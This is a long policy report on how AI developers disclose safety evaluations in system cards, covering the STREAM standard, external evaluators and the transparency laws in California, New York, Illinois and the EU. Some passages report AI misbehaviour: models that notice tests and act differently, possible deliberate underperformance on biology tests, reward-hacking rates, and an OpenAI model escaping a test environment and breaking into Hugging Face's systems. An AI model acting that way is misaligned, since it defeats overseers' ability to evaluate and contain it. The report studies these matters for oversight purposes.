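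Scores vary from run to run, so a system card should give the number of runs and a confidence interval, the range in which the true score probably lies. The highest score can matter as much as the average, because a single dangerous answer may cause harm.

Finally, readers need to know what result would have changed the company's decision. Otherwise, the company can interpret almost any score as reassuring. It can guard against this by telling an outside body in advance which results would count as dangerous. Readers also benefit from knowing which tests inform the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each biological threshold from "additional informational assessments".

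### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard that turns these needs into a checklist. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

| Group | Criteria | What the company should report |
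|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers and how reliably |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, the prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Performance | 3 | Average or highest scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
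| Baselines | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, time for review before release, disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a stricter requirement, worth a full point. For a human baseline, a company meets the minimum by giving the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, it must also explain how it recruited them. The information has to be in the card itself, so a company gets no credit for human scores that the test's designers published elsewhere.

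STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model. McCaslin and colleagues also mention "audit cards", a related proposal by Staufer and colleagues to record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing resources and data available to the evaluators and whether anyone reviewed their work.

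Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report came close to combining the best practices of all three. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another biology test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

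No company met the other seven criteria, even in part. None gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or the conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

This study's three authors also helped write STREAM. Two people began most assessments independently, and the authors sent the results to the companies for comment. The authors chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. System cards have grown a great deal since then, so the figures may not describe current practice.

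### One test from a 2026 card, item by item

The automated tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 include an RNA design task, which bears on CB-2, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examines the task in enough detail to compare it with the main STREAM items.

| STREAM item | The RNA design test |
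|---|---|
| Threat | CB-2. Readers have to infer how skill in RNA design would help someone make a weapon. |
| Importance to the decision | Secondary. Anthropic relied mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's help. |
| Model version | Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1 |
| Elicitation | Two hours of tool calls, a graphics processor and one million tokens |
| Other conditions | The reviewers ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget, or to justify this one. |
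| Human baseline | Participants had instructions to spend no more than two to three hours. |
| Conclusion | The model had not reached CB-2, a judgement Anthropic made with some uncertainty. |
| What would have changed it | Anthropic treated certain weaknesses of the model as disqualifying. |
| Outside confirmation | Anthropic disclosed none for chemical and biological risks. |

The two budgets are the most useful disclosures because they let the reviewers find a possible flaw. The reviewers priced a million tokens at $50 and a comparable research scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of human work costs $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times as much as the tokens. The reviewers themselves estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

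Models often do better on hard tasks when they have more computation, and performance on this test does not seem to have levelled off. CB-2 also concerns well-resourced teams, which would spend more than $50. A low score on this budget is therefore weak evidence that the model could not do better. The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2.

They are more concerned about how much depends on a few experts. The human-run exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. STREAM's first version does not cover such exercises, so a perfect STREAM score for the RNA test would not reflect the evidence that mattered most to Anthropic.

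Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 gives more numbers for such an exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi, who quotes these figures, could not tell from them where the CB-2 threshold lies. A near doubling in the estimated days was not enough to reach it, and readers have no way to know whether a feasibility score of 5 would have been.

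This vagueness is partly a matter of policy. Anthropic's 2026 safety framework relies less on scores that rule a capability in or out and more on overall judgement, according to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the April card for Mythos Preview. That is a reasonable response to tests that have become too easy for the models, but it makes the company's conclusions harder to check. Reed and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the company publish an indicative list of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, which it could revise later.

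### How common the gaps are

Larger studies of documentation suggest that test details are usually missing. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face cards for their December 2025 AI Transparency Atlas and found technical details far more often than information on safety and limits.

| Topic | Share of cards covering it |
|---|---|
| Architecture, computing needs, evaluation metrics | Over 90% each |
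| Safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Uses the model is not meant for | About 60% |
| Interpretability (how the model reaches its outputs) | About 20% |

They also scored 50 models on a weighted scale. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattack for 20%, and training and other data for 15%. Tests for deception are worth four points per model, or 200 points across all 50, and the models lost 148 of those points. They also lost 124 of 200 points on invented facts and 116 of 200 on child safety.

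The Atlas gives higher scores for more detail on each topic, but its scale has no separate item for elicitation, human baselines or uncertainty. A company could therefore score well without giving readers enough information to judge its tests. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all scored about 80%.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked whether public test results came with the minimum settings needed to run the tests again. Their data covered about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For an ordinary benchmark they required only two settings, the maximum length of the answer and the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. Even so, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one required setting. For tests of agents they also looked for the test plan and the limits on the agent, and none of those results included either.

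Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of them.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

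These figures mostly concern general benchmarks, and the database may lack some settings that a company's card reports, so they are indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests. Still, if companies omit the temperature for a mathematics test, where there is little reason for secrecy, fear of misuse cannot explain every gap in their reporting.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that none of the 13 companies it covered disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which test material was also in the training data. A model trained on the test questions may reproduce the answers. This would make it look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but could make it look safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The index also found that no company had made it possible for outsiders to reproduce its tests of the safeguards built into the model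 itself.

Even if a company reports its tests completely, outsiders still need to check whether the results support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman examines this question on AISafetyClaims.org, a separate site from his AI Lab Watch. One of Anthropic's claims about Fable 5.1 shows why it matters. The company reported that its new biology filters trigger 85% less often on harmless elementary questions than those it introduced with Fable 5. R&D World noted that Anthropic published neither the absolute error rate nor the make-up of the test set. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 3%, or from 1% to 0.15%, and a biology teacher would notice the first change much more than the second.

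### Two limits that fuller reporting does not remove

A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi noted that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it in its written reasoning, and argued that future versions will probably always detect tests.

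Pretence by a model affects tests of behaviour most directly, because a model that acts well only under observation will look safe. A model can also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the biology tests for OpenAI's High threshold, and thezvi worried about deliberate underperformance there, though he had no specific evidence of it and the drop may be noise. A full account of the prompts, runs and scores would not settle the matter, because a model that hides an ability can score the same as one that lacks it. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with behaviour in real use, but neither step rules out pretence.

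The company also chooses what to test, which limits what outsiders can check, because a card can be completely open about its tests and still lack an important one. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers found that Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since at least May 2026, when it added the RNA task, although it released several more capable models over the same period.

Safety tests can also reveal risks they weren't designed to measure. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to measure hacking skill.

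Outsiders can choose their own tests if they use released products. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes a public tracker in which the start-up Gray Swan assesses 17 indicators of risk. One of them is reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. But it has commercial ties, because it also develops safety tests with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. Like any customer, it has access to the models only with their safeguards on.

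### What external evaluators add

An external evaluator with special access can test an unreleased model, examine private data and question the staff who ran the company's own tests. How much this outside scrutiny adds depends on the terms of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

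METR reviewed Opus 5.5 without payment, but it had only ten business days and Anthropic could edit its summary. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version so that they could assess risks such as autonomy. It disclosed no equivalent review of chemical and biological risks, so the public got a second opinion only on the subjects Anthropic had arranged for outsiders to review.

Evaluators can protect themselves by keeping the right to publish. SecureBio, which has tested several models before release, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and adds its own rules on independence and transparency. It published its report on GPT-5.5 separately from OpenAI, so readers could compare its account with the developer's.

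The problem of who pays is harder to solve. Deep evaluations are expensive, and an evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues call for evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors, and for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

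The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At the first level, which the paper considers the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they may benefit from a larger market for audits. Their criticism of current arrangements is still persuasive, partly because it applies to their own employers' work.

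In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could follow a model through its development and see tests that are never reported in a system card. They would also have more time than a pre-release review allows. But they would depend on the company for daily access, and working alongside its staff for a long time might make them more sympathetic to them. Their value will depend on whether they can choose their own questions and publish what they find.

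METR has since produced one result that draws on access to Anthropic's internal models. According to thezvi, it estimated that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Soon afterwards, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. thezvi objected that Anthropic could not be confident of this given METR's range, since the company watches for a sustained doubling in the pace of its work. METR's estimate is for a different internal model, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic, but it gives outsiders a number to compare with the company's judgement, which they would otherwise lack. A single report is still much less than the continuous presence the two companies promised.

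### Why companies withhold detail, and the replies

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. A full description of a biological threat could give an attacker ideas, and an account of how testers bypassed the safeguards could serve as instructions. Publishing a test's questions can also spoil it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Elicitation methods may also have commercial value.

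The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has tried to sort these details by risk. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing a study's main findings, public benchmark results and limitations. It would confine full threat models and in-depth methods to trusted networks, and restrict specific weaknesses and private data sets further. The forum adds that the tier for some items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. This is understandable, since an alarming result may be more dangerous to publish, but it could skew the public record towards reassuring results even if every company follows the guidance honestly.

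McCaslin and colleagues reply that most of these concerns call for partial disclosure. A company can black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question and still show how difficult the question is. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question is far less likely to spoil a test than publishing the whole set. Tests can also use unpublished data. *Dyno Therapeutics*, another page of the unofficial notes on Mythos Preview, describes a sequence-design task based on such data, which the model could not have seen in training. The notes still describe the task usefully while the data stays secret, giving its steps and the number of human participants, 57.

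When a detail is too dangerous to publish, STREAM gives credit for confidential review. The company shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then states publicly what it could confirm. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers suggest a similar arrangement for every major release, and cite SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as a model. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they don't have to rely on the company alone.

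Developers could publish many of the omitted details without such an arrangement. The number of questions in a test, the number of runs and the margin of error are of little use to an attacker. Google left human scores out of its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though published papers already contained them.

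## Late and missing system cards, and the rules that now require disclosure

Until 2026, frontier AI developers in the United States published system cards voluntarily, so a company that published one late, or not at all, at most broke a promise. California law now requires a summary of the main safety findings, and New York and Illinois will soon have similar rules. The European Union requires more disclosure, but mostly to regulators rather than the public.

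### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the US government. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

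This promise covers only models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". At the time, that frontier included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under a literal reading, a company could release the second-best model in the world without having to publish a report. The commitments also set no deadline for publishing reports.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations signed a second set of promises, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to provide "public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards. They could withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion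 to the benefit to society. They promised to share even those details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

The Seoul definition of frontier AI is wider than the 2023 definition because it includes models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them. The signatories also promised to assess risks before deploying a model, but they did not say when they would publish the results. A company could therefore test a model in March, publish the results in May and argue that it had kept the commitment.

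### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the model an experimental release, meant to gather feedback before a wider launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days, Google had opened the model to people with free Gemini accounts. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer technical report in June.

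In August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that its models go through rigorous safety checks.

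The parliamentarians' argument from the purpose of the commitments is good, because people can misuse a model whether or not the company calls it experimental, and users had no safety results to consult for three weeks. Their argument from the wording is weaker, because the Seoul text sets no deadline.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI also put some of the model's safety results on a new web page.

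This defence fits the 2023 commitments, which cover only models beyond the existing frontier. It is also reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because a model weaker than one already on sale probably adds little to what an attacker can do. But a less capable model can still be worse at refusing harmful requests or more likely to deceive its users, and a system card would normally report on both. xAI, another signatory of the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its card until August.

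Google disputed when a model counts as released, and OpenAI disputed which models are important enough to report on, but neither openly rejected the idea of reporting. Companies can also disagree with their critics about when an updated model counts as new.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but concludes that not all developers report consistently or fully enough.

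The law covers frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. The same applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model. For smaller developers, the report is little more than a label. It gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise:

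- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow the framework for this model

A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The definition excludes bias, invented facts and most everyday misuse, although the companies had promised in 2023 to report on fairness and bias.

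The law also does not require the summaries to describe how hard a company tried to elicit a capability, how human experts did on the same test, or what result would have stopped the launch. Legislators encourage companies to match or exceed the industry's best practices in their reports, but expressly do not require it.

Companies may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting it allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But because companies need only summarize their risk assessments, they can probably leave out a good deal without redacting anything.

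Some of what developers tell California never reaches the public directly, so the state can know about an unreleased model that the public has never heard of. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days, and from 2027 the office will produce an anonymised annual report on them.

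A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement covered by the law, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and simplified the disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For the largest developers it is a much smaller share, so bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

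### How SB 53 would treat the 2025 cases

If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google probably could not have relied on the word "experimental". Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving access to a small group of outside testers would clearly fall under this exception. Offering the model in an app open to the general public would be much harder to defend as development or evaluation, although Google could have pointed out that it was collecting feedback.

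OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would not have helped it under SB 53 either, because whether the law covers a model depends on the computing power used to train it, not on how it ranks against rivals. OpenAI has not disclosed that figure for GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the law would have covered the model.

A fixed number prevents arguments about which models are at the frontier, but outsiders usually cannot check a model's figure. A company can also train a small, capable model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the statute doesn't specify whether the larger model's computation counts. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that the law applies.

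The law is least helpful on updated models. It does not define "substantially modified" and instead requires each large developer to describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to require a new report. Each developer must publish and follow its own criteria, which is an improvement on deciding each case privately, but two companies could make similar updates and only one of them would have to report.

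### What the European Union keeps for regulators

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, including its evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give information to businesses that build on the model. They must publish a summary of the training content in a format set by the EU's AI Office.

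The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act doesn't require providers to publish anything like a system card.

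In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model with systemic risk, generally before putting the model on the market. The report covers much of what a good system card would, such as the company's risk assessment, its test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company has to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

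OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

European officials may therefore learn more about a model than any reader of its system card. That could make the model safer if they have the staff and the will to question what they receive. But raters see little of this material, so even an excellent report to the AI Office may not improve a company's score. The Act allowed the Commission to fine these providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, this is a far greater threat than California's penalty.

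### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's SB 53, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's sentence about creating more transparency almost word for word.

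Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), its requirements are much like California's, including a published framework and a transparency report before each deployment, but it also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

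The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its main duties start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the framework and the audits, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives the same date for transparency reporting. Companies must publish the audit reports with appropriate redactions and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). They must keep the unredacted reports for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

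| Rule | Status | What the public should get | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary, 2023 | Reports on significant new models beyond the current frontier | Information on risks and on attempts to get around safeguards |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, 2024 | A safety framework and an account of how the company carries it out, with exceptions | Details too sensitive to publish |
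| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A transparency report by the time of deployment; from large developers, also a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| EU AI Act | Applies to new models since August 2025 | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents |
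| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, 2025 | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model report |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers' safety protocols, under rules close to California's | Incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027; framework, transparency reports and audits from 2028 | A safety framework, transparency reports and redacted audit reports | Incident reports; copies of audit reports |

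Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the audit goes beyond documents the developer writes about itself. But Latham & Watkins call it a compliance audit, and a company with weak rules could pass one by following them. The developer also hires the auditor, which raises the same concern about independence as paid safety evaluations.

Davis Wright Tremaine think the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. Other states may join. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace these duties with weaker or stronger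 ones.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

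The accusation depends on the wording of OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking such a promise would be illegal.

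OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

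Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It thought OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release in any case.

The last point seems the strongest, because even if OpenAI had always intended its reading, it explained that reading in the report on the model that needed it. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but may not require this of a company that only clarifies the old wording. Anthropic's critics raised a similar objection when the company called its new threshold for biological weapons a clarification.

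SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework required, and the company's admission that the text was ambiguous could help either side.

The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The press does not appear to have reported any enforcement action over the launch since. The lack of public action is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, because the office may have investigated privately or lacked the expertise to pursue the matter.

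*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this difficulty. It argued that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In this case, a watchdog found the apparent conflict by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company had published about the model, but it could not see the internal evidence on autonomy. An auditor under the Illinois law might see that evidence, and would have to decide whether the safeguards were required.

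*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by a Carnegie Endowment group, is more hopeful about SB 53. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while relying on companies to design their own risk management. But it also says that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be. The group knows the subject well, though some members have since moved to organisations with a stake in it, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services.

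### How a legal minimum can become a maximum

A legal duty makes skipping a system card riskier. Under the voluntary commitments, a company could save time by publishing late and risk only criticism. Now any large developer that releases a covered model in California without a report breaks the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 turns existing promises into duties, which holds companies that do not keep those promises to the same standard as companies that do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

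However, the law also gives companies a reason to publish less, because a company that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments it can violate. If OpenAI's framework had never mentioned safeguards against misaligned models, the Midas Project would have had no legal complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made the related point that SB 53 demands little. He said a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and change it when necessary.

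Detailed system cards carry a similar risk. Each additional claim about catastrophic risk could turn out to be misleading, and although the good-faith exception reduces that danger, a legal dispute would still be expensive. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to publish only the four required summaries, since it could still truthfully tell critics that it complies with the law.

The 2023 commitments could also lead to the same result, because the companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that SB 53 has now replaced its promise to report publicly, even though the state law omits fairness and bias and requires only summaries of the risk assessments. Critics could reply that a state law about catastrophic risk does not cover substantially the same issues, and the text of the commitments does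 not settle which reading is right.

So far, the largest developers have kept publishing more than the law requires. Anthropic and Google still release safety reports of more than 200 pages, much more than SB 53 requires. Companies still have other reasons to publish, such as reassuring customers and recruiting researchers. If disclosure shrinks, it will probably shrink first in areas the law doesn't cover, such as bias, and at companies that already publish little. Checking only that a card exists would miss much of this, because a company can cut the details of its tests and keep the conclusions.

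In August 2026, after one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the proposals would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development. These changes would extend the law to dangers that arise before a release, but they would not require companies to disclose more in their system cards.

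## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 listed items it discloses. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that can serve many purposes. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on one model each for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025. That edition was still current in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

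### The 100 indicators

The indicators follow a model from its raw materials to its effects on the world.

| Group | Indicators | Examples | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (inputs) | 34 | Sources of training data, computing power, energy use, cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release | 13.8 |
| Downstream (use and effects) | 36 | Number of users, usage policy, system prompt, incident reports | 17.8 |

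Each indicator has a one-line definition, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. Companies get no partial credit. Meta, for example, disclosed the type of chip it used to train Llama 4 but not the number, so it did not earn the point for that indicator, which requires both.

Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for a vague statement, such as that its model can generate text. Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. They relaxed other indicators because companies had disclosed nothing on certain topics. Many indicators now cover only the five largest items, such as the five largest sources of licensed data.

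### From evidence to score

In spring 2025 the team contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. Seven agreed: Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, IBM, and two smaller companies that sell models to businesses, AI21 Labs and Writer. They had four weeks, or up to six on request. They could include facts they had never published, because the team would make the reports public.

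The team wrote the reports for six more companies it considered too important to omit: Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Midjourney. The other ten companies did not take part. One said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

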